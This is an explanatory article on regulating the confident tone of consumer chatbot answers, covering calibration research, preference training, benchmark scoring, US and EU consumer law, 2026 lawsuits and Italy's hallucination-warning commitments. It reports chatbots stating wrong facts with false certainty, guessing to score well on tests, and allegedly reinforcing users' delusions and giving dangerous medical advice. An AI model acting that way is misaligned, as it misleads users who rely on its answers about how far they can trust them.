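# Regulating persuasive confidence and fluency in consumer AI answers

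## What makes an AI answer sound certain

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the AI summaries above ordinary search results, answer questions in fluent prose that reads much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether consumer law should address this style of answering separately from the errors themselves. Their disagreement is partly technical, about where the assured tone comes from and how much of it a company decides.

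In September 2025 researchers at Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked several AI tools, "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" The figure was deliberately wrong, as the yearly limit for an Isa, a UK account that shelters savings or investments from tax, was £20,000. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that ChatGPT missed the mistake and confidently gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have put a saver in breach of tax rules. Microsoft's Copilot also missed it, while Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure.

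An answer like ChatGPT's can mislead in more than one way. It relies on the false claim that a person may put £25,000 a year into Isas. It also gives a false signal of certainty, because it includes no warning that the figure needs checking. Persuasive style is separate from both and consists of smooth sentences, headings, a neat table, and a friendly, expert manner.

An answer's accuracy, expressed certainty and style can vary independently. If a system has no information about someone's birthday but states a date flatly and happens to be right, it has still misrepresented how certain it is. "I'm not sure, but I think the limit is £25,000" gives the wrong limit but signals the uncertainty fairly. A well-presented answer can also be inaccurate. When Which? tested five tools on personal finance in 2026, Copilot scored highest for clarity and context, at 71%, with many answers set out as checklists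 or tables, but it scored 66% for accuracy. Perplexity scored 68% for clarity and context and 58% for accuracy. These gaps are only a rough guide, because "clarity and context" measures more than polish and, as Google objected, 15 questions are too few to be representative.

A link to a source makes an answer look well researched and implies that the linked page supports the claim. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the sources cited for them. Such a claim may still be true, but the link falsely implies that the source supports it.

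Researchers call the match between stated confidence and accuracy calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other percentages. A system can be wrong often and still be well calibrated, provided its stated confidence is correspondingly low. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can reply "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge of the language has the harder task of estimating how far its answer can be trusted.

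Expressed uncertainty is a word such as "probably" or a number such as "70%" that shows the reader how sure the system is of its answer. The words are imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Abstention means giving no answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more detail. The standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is neither expressed uncertainty nor abstention, because it is the same for every answer.

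### Where the assured tone comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of that text states things without expressing doubt. A tax guide simply gives the rule, and people who do not know the rule seldom write tax guides. A model that learns to continue such text learns its certain tone along with its grammar.

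How certain a text sounds also varies with its genre. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in different kinds of text and found "100" very often in newspaper articles, where quoted speakers profess absolute certainty, and "50" much more often in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. A model's expressed confidence may therefore depend partly on the kind of text a question resembles, regardless of how likely the model is to be right.

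Pretraining also explains why fluency is such a poor guide to truth. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models learn them almost perfectly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a theorem by comparing two tasks: writing valid statements, and sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. For a calibrated model they prove that, roughly,

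error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

When a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, as with a birthday that the training text never mentions, it must make errors when it writes, and it will make them in fluent English. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

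Models seem to lose their tendency to hedge after pretraining. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared early and finished versions of models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families. The versions straight out of pretraining produced more hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe") than strengtheners ("I'm 100% certain"), while the finished versions produced more strengtheners than hedges. In between, developers had trained the models on sample questions and answers. Ulmer and colleagues found more strengtheners than hedges in three of four public datasets of this kind, although many of the expressions they counted were ambiguous. But the GPT-3 version that had gone through only this step after pretraining still produced more hedges. That leaves the last stage, preference training, as the most likely cause.

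Preference training works in three steps. Human raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and so can score any answer. The chatbot then trains towards high scores. *The Polite Liar*, an essay on this process, holds that raters reward fluency and confidence and penalise admissions of doubt, so that the chatbot learns to produce *The Polite Liar* (2025)

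 of its title, a system whose output looks like knowledge because raters reward that look. The essay argues this and does not measure it.

In the rating datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters disliked expressions of doubt but showed no preference for expressions of certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, while strengtheners, which express certainty, appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. The gap in hedging is small, but an open-source reward model trained on such data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened statements 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Training of this kind pushes a chatbot towards plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott", which people in Zhou and colleagues' experiments still took as a sign of confidence.

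Later models show the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in identifying it fell by an average of 22.6%. These models are openly available, so extending the finding to ChatGPT or Gemini is an inference.

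Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's own charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and worse calibrated after reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes preference training. The charts cover the probabilities that the model assigns internally to multiple-choice options. Ulmer and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence stated as a number became better calibrated after preference training, so the training does not worsen every measure of confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, tracing inflated confidence statements to a small group of components inside the model that are insensitive to whether the answer is correct. If so, the model may contain usable information about its uncertainty that its wording does not reflect.

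The company then builds a product around the model and writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. These can change how much doubt an answer expresses. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models under different instructions about who was speaking to whom. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words, in numbers, or not at all. When told to answer as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. The added doubt was not necessarily better placed, though, and calibration varied widely from one role to the next.

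The length and layout of an AI answer depend partly on product decisions and partly on training. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Developers can evidently change traits like this, but they don't always get the result they want.

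### Why models guess

Tone is only half of the problem. A system with no good answer could abstain, and often it produces a specific, plausible falsehood instead. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a student in an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. A guess earns

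0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

points on average, and abstention earns 0. However slim the chance, guessing never does worse. Now let each wrong answer cost one point. The same guess earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4,

and abstention, still worth 0, becomes the better policy. More generally, if a wrong answer costs L points, a guess pays only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

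Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Such scoring can hide large differences in error rates, as OpenAI's figures for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model is two points more accurate, but with a one-point penalty for each error, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

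A follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how this affects a developer's choices. It tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Across 4,326 questions, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who judges by accuracy would therefore reject it, even though it raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error lost one point. The models were also poor at estimating their chances of being correct. When the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing three or nine points per error, all four models scored worse without the safeguard than if they had never answered.

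Most of the researchers behind this argument worked at OpenAI, and they place much of the blame on scoreboards that the whole industry shares. That explanation is convenient for a developer, but companies don't have to train for the leaderboard, and alternatives exist. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out conditions under which a training reward favours both accuracy and calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better calibration across 16 benchmarks from a change in training. The exam argument also doesn't explain the certain tone, because it only sorts answers into right, wrong and abstained. It explains why a model guesses, but the raters' dislike of hedges better explains why the model leaves out "I think" when it does.

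### What a company chooses

A legal argument about design usually has to identify someone who chose the feature or could have changed it. The company plainly chooses some parts of how an AI answer is presented. It writes the system prompt, sets the layout, decides whether and where links appear, and words the reminder to double-check. A business that builds its service on another firm's model makes these choices too, although it did not train the model.

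The gaps in what a model has learned are at the other extreme. OpenAI did not decide that ChatGPT should miss a planted error about Isas, and no one could list in advance every fact a model will get wrong.

The reluctance to hedge and the readiness to guess lie between the two, and most of the legal dispute concerns them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, class expressions of certainty as a characteristic of the model and interface design as one of the system around it. That division is sensible for research, but a lawyer could not treat the model's characteristics as beyond the company's control. Although no employee writes the confident sentence about the £25,000, employees instruct the raters, select the reward model, choose the scores used to compare versions, and can test the result before release. Fein and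 colleagues substantially reduced the penalty on hedged answers by editing the reward models' internal representations, with little labelled data and no significant loss of accuracy on a standard test. OpenAI already states in its published guidelines for its models that indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. A company in that position would struggle to call the tone an accident, though it could fairly reply that no known method makes the expressed doubt reliable in every answer.

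There are five competing views on what the law should do. One is that existing law against deceiving consumers is enough, and regulators need only apply it to AI answers. Another is that companies should have to warn users that a confident answer may be wrong. A stricter proposal would ban false certainty as manipulative design, like interfaces that trick people into purchases. Some scholars would go beyond presentation and impose a duty of truthfulness on the companies that supply the answers. The fifth view is that the law should not regulate style.

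## The view that existing law against deceiving consumers is enough

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The ban is not limited to particular technologies, and neither are similar statutes in every American state or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. Opponents of new rules therefore argue that a company already breaks the law if its chatbot's assured manner misleads people about something that matters, and that there is no reason to forbid a manner that misleads nobody.

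People with very different politics defend parts of this view. The privacy group EPIC says in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law has an AI exemption, though it says only that existing law applies, not that it suffices. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Purnell and Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cite a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills. They want states to enforce their general laws against fraud and consumer harm and stop building separate regimes for AI. Sayyed ran the policy planning office of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, from 2018 to 2021. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) goes further, arguing that the agency's policy statements of 1980 and 1983 already supply the necessary framework.

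None of them was writing about tone. Whether their argument covers tone depends on how the legal tests apply to a wrong answer that sounds certain.

### Deceptive practices in US law

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material. Material means likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product or service. The agency need not show that the practice fooled any particular person, as the media policy group Free Press (2026) notes, and according to Sayyed the company's motive is irrelevant. So a company could not defend a misleading tone by showing that it emerged unintentionally from training.

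The hardest question is whether tone counts as a representation. In ChatGPT's answer about the Isa, the explicit claims concerned savings, and only the flat wording implied that they were reliable. US law covers implied claims, but unless such a claim is "reasonably clear from the face" of what a company has said, the FTC needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers understand it that way. This usually comes from surveys or from copy tests, in which researchers show people the material and ask what they took it to mean. A court could therefore accept confident wording as a claim of reliability, but only with proof, and Sayyed would require that proof for each company separately. Zhou and colleagues' finding that people read plain statements as confident would help, but an enforcer would still have to show that users of a particular product take the confidence as a sign that the answer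 is right.

An enforcer could also treat the missing caveat as an omission. Suppose a company's own tests show that its chatbot gets a certain kind of tax question wrong four times in ten, but the chatbot still answers such questions without a caveat. The company then knows something that users would want to know when they ask. The FTC may sometimes presume what consumers believe in omission cases, which makes this route easier, but at other times it must prove that too.

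The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect perfect accuracy, because the companies warn that their chatbots make mistakes. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic's consumer terms warn of material inaccuracies in outputs "even if they appear accurate". But a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate, and fine print does not correct a prominent impression to the contrary. Sayyed accepts both points, though he otherwise shares much of ICLE's position. ICLE also overlooks that a person can know chatbots are sometimes wrong and still assume that an unqualified, detailed answer is right.

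Many answers fall outside the test. The FTC generally does not pursue subjective claims or correctly stated opinions, because nobody can show them to be true or false. It also generally leaves alone puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary people do not take seriously. Sayyed considers the slogan "Like an expert in your pocket" puffery, and would keep the agency away from advice about a marriage or answers to contested historical questions. An answer about the Isa limit is different because anyone can look the limit up. Even a successful case over tone would probably reach only factual answers like this one.

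The FTC usually presumes that claims about health, safety or how well a product works are material, and reliability is surely part of how well a chatbot works. It is less clear which consumer decision counts. Confident answers may persuade someone to keep paying for ChatGPT, which is a decision about OpenAI's product, or to put too much into an Isa, which is a decision about a bank's product. The phrase "a product or service" is wide enough to cover both, but the FTC's AI cases have dealt with how companies describe their own tools. DoNotPay offered its chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer, and Evolv said its scanners could detect weapons. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when the FTC put the figure for general text at 53%. The Workado case shows that the FTC can readily use existing law against overstated reliability, provided that the company states it as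 a number in an advertisement.

### Unfair practices

A practice can also be unlawful because it is unfair, even if it makes no representation to consumers. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An unfairness case avoids the dispute over what an answer's tone implies, but it requires evidence of harm.

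A tax penalty or a wrong dose of medicine would count as injury, but annoyance at an inaccurate answer would not, because the test ordinarily excludes emotional and other subjective harms. A company would reply that users can avoid injury by checking an answer or trying a competitor. But someone who cannot tell which of a chatbot's answers are guesses does not know which to check, and checking all of them removes much of the reason for asking. Sayyed accepts that the existence of alternatives alone does not make an injury avoidable when the practice that causes it is undisclosed and hard to detect.

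A case over tone would most likely fail when the benefits are weighed against the harm. The FTC would have to show that a less assured style would have prevented more harm than it caused. But plain answers are quicker to read, and Kalai and colleagues found that safeguards against guessing can reduce accuracy. ICLE adds that an unfairness claim over inaccurate answers would treat speech itself as the injury, and would therefore conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

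### The EU directive

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to conduct "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product to consumers", and products include digital services. The directive plainly covers advertisements for a chatbot and what a shop's chatbot tells customers about the shop's goods. It less clearly covers ChatGPT's answer to a question about tax. A regulator would argue that each answer is part of supplying the service. OpenAI could reply that the answer is the service itself and not a commercial message about it.

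Under Article 6 of the directive, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even where every fact is correct. The deception must concern something on a list that includes the product's main characteristics and its price, and it must be likely to cause the consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The reference to overall presentation covers tone more clearly than the American test does, but only where the deception concerns something on the list. The Isa limit is not a characteristic of ChatGPT, so a regulator would have to argue that the flat answer deceives people about ChatGPT itself, whose characteristics include its fitness for purpose and the results users can expect from it.

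Under Article 7, a trader makes a misleading omission by leaving out, hiding or obscuring material information that the average consumer needs for an informed transactional decision, if this is likely to change the decision. A high error rate on a particular kind of question could be such information. Italy's competition authority has used these rules to press chatbot companies for clearer warnings about errors.

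The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", which suggests someone who would check an AI answer. But in *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair this consumer's decisions, so courts could consider evidence that people trust machines too readily. Where a trader can foresee that a practice will affect a group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the practice is judged by its effect on the average member of that group.

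A transactional decision is a consumer's decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or whether to use a contractual right. The Court of Justice reads this broadly and has included a shopper's decision to enter a shop. In guidance from 2021, the European Commission extended the term to a user's decision to continue using a free online service. A free chatbot can therefore fall under the directive, though the relevant decision may be to keep chatting rather than to act on the advice.

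In a case about the Hungarian cable company UPC, the court also held that a single wrong statement to a single customer can be a misleading practice. UPC had given a subscriber the wrong end date for a period he had paid for. It made no difference that the company had not meant to mislead him or that he could have found the right date himself. A company whose customer service chatbot invents a refund policy would be in much the same position.

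### What the FTC has said about confident answers

*The Luring Test*, a May 2023 post on the FTC's business blog, discussed the trust that people place in chatbots. Atleson, a lawyer in the agency's advertising division, wrote that many chatbots "answer queries in confident language even when those answers are fictional". Atleson wrote that people also give chatbots unearned trust because they tend to think of machines as impartial, and because a chatbot that says "I" and uses emojis can seem to understand them and take their side. The post warned companies against using that trust to steer people, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or work. Manipulation can be deceptive or unfair, Atleson wrote, "when it causes people to take actions contrary to their intended goals".

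Atleson's post is the clearest link that anyone at the agency has drawn between confident wording and Section 5, but the link is indirect. He gave confident language as a reason people trust chatbots, and he told companies not to exploit that trust, for example through ads tailored to individuals or placed inside answers without a clear label. He did not describe a wrong answer stated without hedging as unlawful by itself.

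The agency has since moved away from that approach. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that in March 2025 it deleted more than 300 posts from its website, most of them from Khan's time as chair, which was also when Atleson wrote. Its newer position appears in a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in July 2026 in response to an order from President Trump. The FTC (2026) announced the proposal as a response to companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that the proposal does not target ordinary hallucinations. Under the proposal, a wrong answer that results from technical limits does not by itself raise a problem under Section 5, although the agency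 had earlier complained of fictional answers in confident language.

A company that misstates how likely its system is to hallucinate could still be deceiving people, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026). An enforcer might also make the untested argument that a chatbot which answers without hedging, whatever its chance of being right, misstates that likelihood in every answer.

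The other possible basis for applying existing law is the FTC's distinction between technical limits and design. Under the proposal, a company deceives people if it deliberately puts another aim above accuracy without telling them. Preference training arguably does something similar when it discourages hedging, though its purpose is to make answers more helpful, and no company sets out to hide doubt. Sayyed would rule out this argument by having the FTC state that ordinary training towards several aims at once does not violate Section 5.

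The proposal may also help a case over tone, though its drafters did not intend this. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes it as saying that consumers have a "reasonable expectation" that AI systems aim at truthful and accurate outputs. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) objected that AI outputs are not inherently neutral and reliable. Both may be right, because a consumer can reasonably expect accuracy from a product that lacks it, and deception law exists to address that gap.

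### The lawsuits of 2026

States began to use their own consumer laws against OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued first, on June 1. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls, which suggests that it aims to rebut the company's own claims. According to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the state's main charge is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while concealing risks such as self-harm, violence and addiction. Only the word "reliable" in that charge bears on accuracy, and it refers to the marketing.

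On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The Arizona attorney general's office presented its suit as a case about deception over ChatGPT's safety (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving them. In November, California sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims and models that it said could endanger the public (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

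The October suits contain the allegation that comes closest to addressing how answers are presented. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states say that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Agreeableness does affect how answers sound, but it differs from certainty, since a chatbot can hesitantly go along with a user's mistake or flatly contradict a user who is right. In the official summaries and press accounts of these suits, no state objects to unwarranted certainty as such.

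A private lawsuit comes closer to addressing tone. David Rosenthal, a man from Washington state, is suing OpenAI over a mental health crisis that put him in hospital. He says that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him instructions on doses and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026). Reassurance is partly a matter of tone, but his legal theory is that the advice was unlicensed, which would be true even if ChatGPT had hedged it.

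In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer law, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. From there the inquiry could extend to overconfident answers, but the agency has not said that it will.

### When a company's own chatbot misinforms its customers

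Existing law works best where a business uses a chatbot to speak to its own customers. Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after a grandmother died. The chatbot said passengers could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused the claim. The airline then argued, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled for Moffatt in February 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

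The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more trustworthy than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

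*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary and would apply easily to other cases. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had taken a similar position on banks in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). Where the law requires a bank to give accurate information, a chatbot's wrong answer may put the bank in breach.

Air Canada would probably have lost even if its chatbot had sounded doubtful, because the airline was responsible for knowing its own fares. OpenAI has no comparable duty to know the Isa rules. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued the company for defamation over an accusation that ChatGPT had made up. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that the tool could be wrong. Defamation and consumer protection have different legal tests, so the case does not settle how Section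 5 applies. But it suggests that courts will be more reluctant to hold a company responsible for its chatbot's statements about the world at large than for statements about the company's own terms.

### Gaps and replies

Critics can fairly object that existing law protects no one from overconfident answers if it covers them only in theory. The cases so far concern advertising, harm to minors and businesses that misstate their own policies. Defenders can answer that the FTC has the power to act even though it has not yet brought such a case. If surveys showed that users take flat wording as a promise of accuracy, the agency could already bring a case over that implied claim. If surveys showed that they don't, the lack of cases would be the right result. Sayyed suggests that the FTC find out what companies represent and what consumers expect by using Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets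 it demand information from companies. The defenders' reply is good as far as it goes, but it depends on the FTC being willing to investigate, and the agency's proposal sets hallucinations aside.

Free answers raise another difficulty because consumer law developed around purchases. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a rash buys nothing, but may be harmed by not seeing a doctor. The American test is broad enough to cover this, since it refers to consumers' conduct as well as their decisions, and free services count as services. In Europe, a regulator could rely on the user's decision to keep using the chatbot. But in both places, the legal argument would then concern the user's relationship with the chatbot company rather than the harm from leaving the rash untreated.

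Defenders also expect competition to help protect consumers. ICLE argues that companies whose chatbots keep giving bad answers will lose users, and notes how quickly Google revised its chatbot after public criticism of false and politically charged outputs. The FTC examines cases closely before suing over products that are cheap, often bought and easy to judge, because it expects the market to punish deceptive sellers. This reasoning only partly applies to chatbots. People noticed Google's errors because they were conspicuous, but a saver who accepts a wrong Isa limit may not find out until the tax authority writes, and has no reason to switch chatbots before then.

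Enforcing existing law through lawsuits can be slow. The state suits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began in 2023 with 42 attorneys general and ended in August 2026 with an $18 billion settlement. A chatbot company can replace its model several times in three years. But Meta agreed to stronger protections for children and, as Levy reports, quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, so a single large case can influence a whole industry. The FTC can also make binding general rules about deceptive practices under Section 18 of the FTC Act, which Sayyed regards as the proper route to any industry-wide duty. That process is slow too, since it requires advance notice and hearings, and courts can review the rules.

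In the most systematic test of this view, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the law firm AWO looked for a route to redress under UK law in four realistic situations. An assistant fails to notice that a user's mental health is getting worse, an assistant manages purchases and investments against the user's interests, an assistant linked to a legal centre gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims, and a companion chatbot gradually shifts a user's politics. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, reports that the two organisations struggled to find an effective route in any of them.

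The legal advice case is the closest to a confident wrong answer, and several of the obstacles Smakman describes apply to it. The user may have to prove that the developer fell below a standard of care, yet no one has settled what that standard is for a hallucination. Data protection law entitles the user to general information about how a company processes personal data, but not to an explanation of how the assistant produced a particular answer. The law may also expect people to have taken opportunities to limit their loss, so a user who stopped checking because the assistant sounded confident could have a weaker claim, even though that confidence helped cause the loss.

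These findings are stronger evidence against relying on individuals to sue than against public enforcement, since a regulator can demand documents and need not wait for a user to notice an error. Since April 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Defenders of existing law can point to that power as the missing remedy. To use it against a confident answer, the authority would still need evidence that the wording misled the average consumer into a transactional decision.

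## The view that companies should have to warn users

Supporters of compulsory warnings accept that chatbots will keep making mistakes in confident prose, and want users to know this before they rely on an answer. A warning is easy to add. Mistral, the French company behind the chatbot Le Chat, promised an Italian regulator that it would put one on its website within a day and in its app within a week, according to PPC Land. A warning also doesn't change the answers, so no official has to decide what is true or how a chatbot should sound. Users can decide for themselves how much to check, ignoring the warning when they want a limerick and ringing a pharmacist when they are working out a child's dose of paracetamol.

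OpenAI and Anthropic already tell users that their chatbots make mistakes. A legal duty could still add something, because a company that warns voluntarily chooses the wording, language and placement, and has little commercial reason to make the warning prominent. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* argues that if people can come to harm by relying too much on a product, telling them so at the point of use is a basic duty of consumer protection.

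### Italy's three cases

Between April and June 2025, Italy's competition authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, opened cases against Mistral, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Scaleup, a Turkish firm whose Nova AI service gives users access to several other companies' chatbots. It announced the end of all three cases on 30 April 2026 in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). Each company had offered commitments, which the authority made binding without finding that any of them had broken the law.

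In AGCM's charge against DeepSeek, published in *Bollettino N. 23 del 16 giugno 2025* (2025), officials considered the only notice in the chat window too generic to alert an average consumer to invented information. It read "AI-generated, for reference only", in English even when the user wrote in Italian and received an Italian answer. DeepSeek admitted in its terms of use that outputs might contain errors, but the terms were also only in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage and follow a link to find them.

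The officials' theory of harm was that people choose a chatbot, and act on its answers, in the mistaken belief that they can fully rely on it. They described choosing DeepSeek over a competitor as a "commercial decision", the Italian term for what the EU directive calls a transactional decision. The chatbot was free, but they cited an Italian court ruling that consumer law can cover a free service when the trader's messages serve to "hook" the consumer. They also argued that the missing warning could distort people's later decisions about health, money or the law. On that theory, consumer law would cover a user's reliance on a wrong answer as well as the choice of app.

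PPC Land reports that the authority determined the point about free chatbots. In the DeepSeek case, however, the point was part of the charge, and the case ended without a finding of infringement to confirm it.

DeepSeek told the authority that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its existing notices were enough, according to AGCM (2025). According to AGCM (2026), Mistral argued that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, that its help centre had a page on the subject, and that Le Chat's answers generally advised users to check them where necessary. The authority accepted the companies' commitments without ruling on these arguments. If Mistral is right that users already know chatbots make mistakes, a company doesn't mislead them by saying nothing about it, but a warning under the chat box doesn't teach them anything either.

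### What the companies promised

All three companies agreed to a permanent warning in Italian beside the chat box. Their other commitments differ.

| | DeepSeek | Mistral (Le Chat) | Nova AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line beside the chat box | Always check the answers, which may contain inaccuracies | Le Chat can make mistakes; check the answers | AI answers may not be accurate; check the information |
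| At sign-up | The same warning | A link to the terms of service | The same warning |
| Inside answers | An extra line in medical, legal and financial answers | No commitment | No commitment |
| Other promises | Italian terms of use; investment in reducing hallucinations | Fuller warning in the terms; Italian version of the whole website | Clear explanation that the service only gives access to other companies' chatbots |

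AGCM judged DeepSeek's new warning effective because of its wording, language, colour, type size and link to the terms of use. It thought that the word "always" strengthened the advice to check, and that explicitly mentioning inaccuracies was clearer than saying "for reference only". These judgements about drafting are sensible, but AGCM cited no evidence that people notice such a warning or check more answers because of it. Experiments would be needed to test whether they do.

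DeepSeek ends answers on sensitive subjects with an extra line that reads, in translation, "This answer is generated by AI. Check its accuracy." It already put an English notice in such answers, with the same "for reference only" wording, so only the language and the instruction to check are new. This is still the only commitment that places a warning in the answer itself.

DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations concerns the model itself. DeepSeek (2025) committed to filtering unreliable material out of its training data, training the model on questions and answers aimed at hallucinations, and having its reward model penalise hallucinated answers. The chatbot would also draw on live web searches that favour authoritative sources. Much of this was not new, as DeepSeek wrote that it had already optimised its reward model and equipped the chatbot with live search. The authority welcomed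 the plan as an experiment in self-correction, but considered the warnings sufficient without it.

PPC Land points out that DeepSeek has to report that it has carried out these measures but doesn't have to show a measurable fall in errors. It could keep its promise without lowering its error rate. Even a large fall in errors might not change the tone of its answers.

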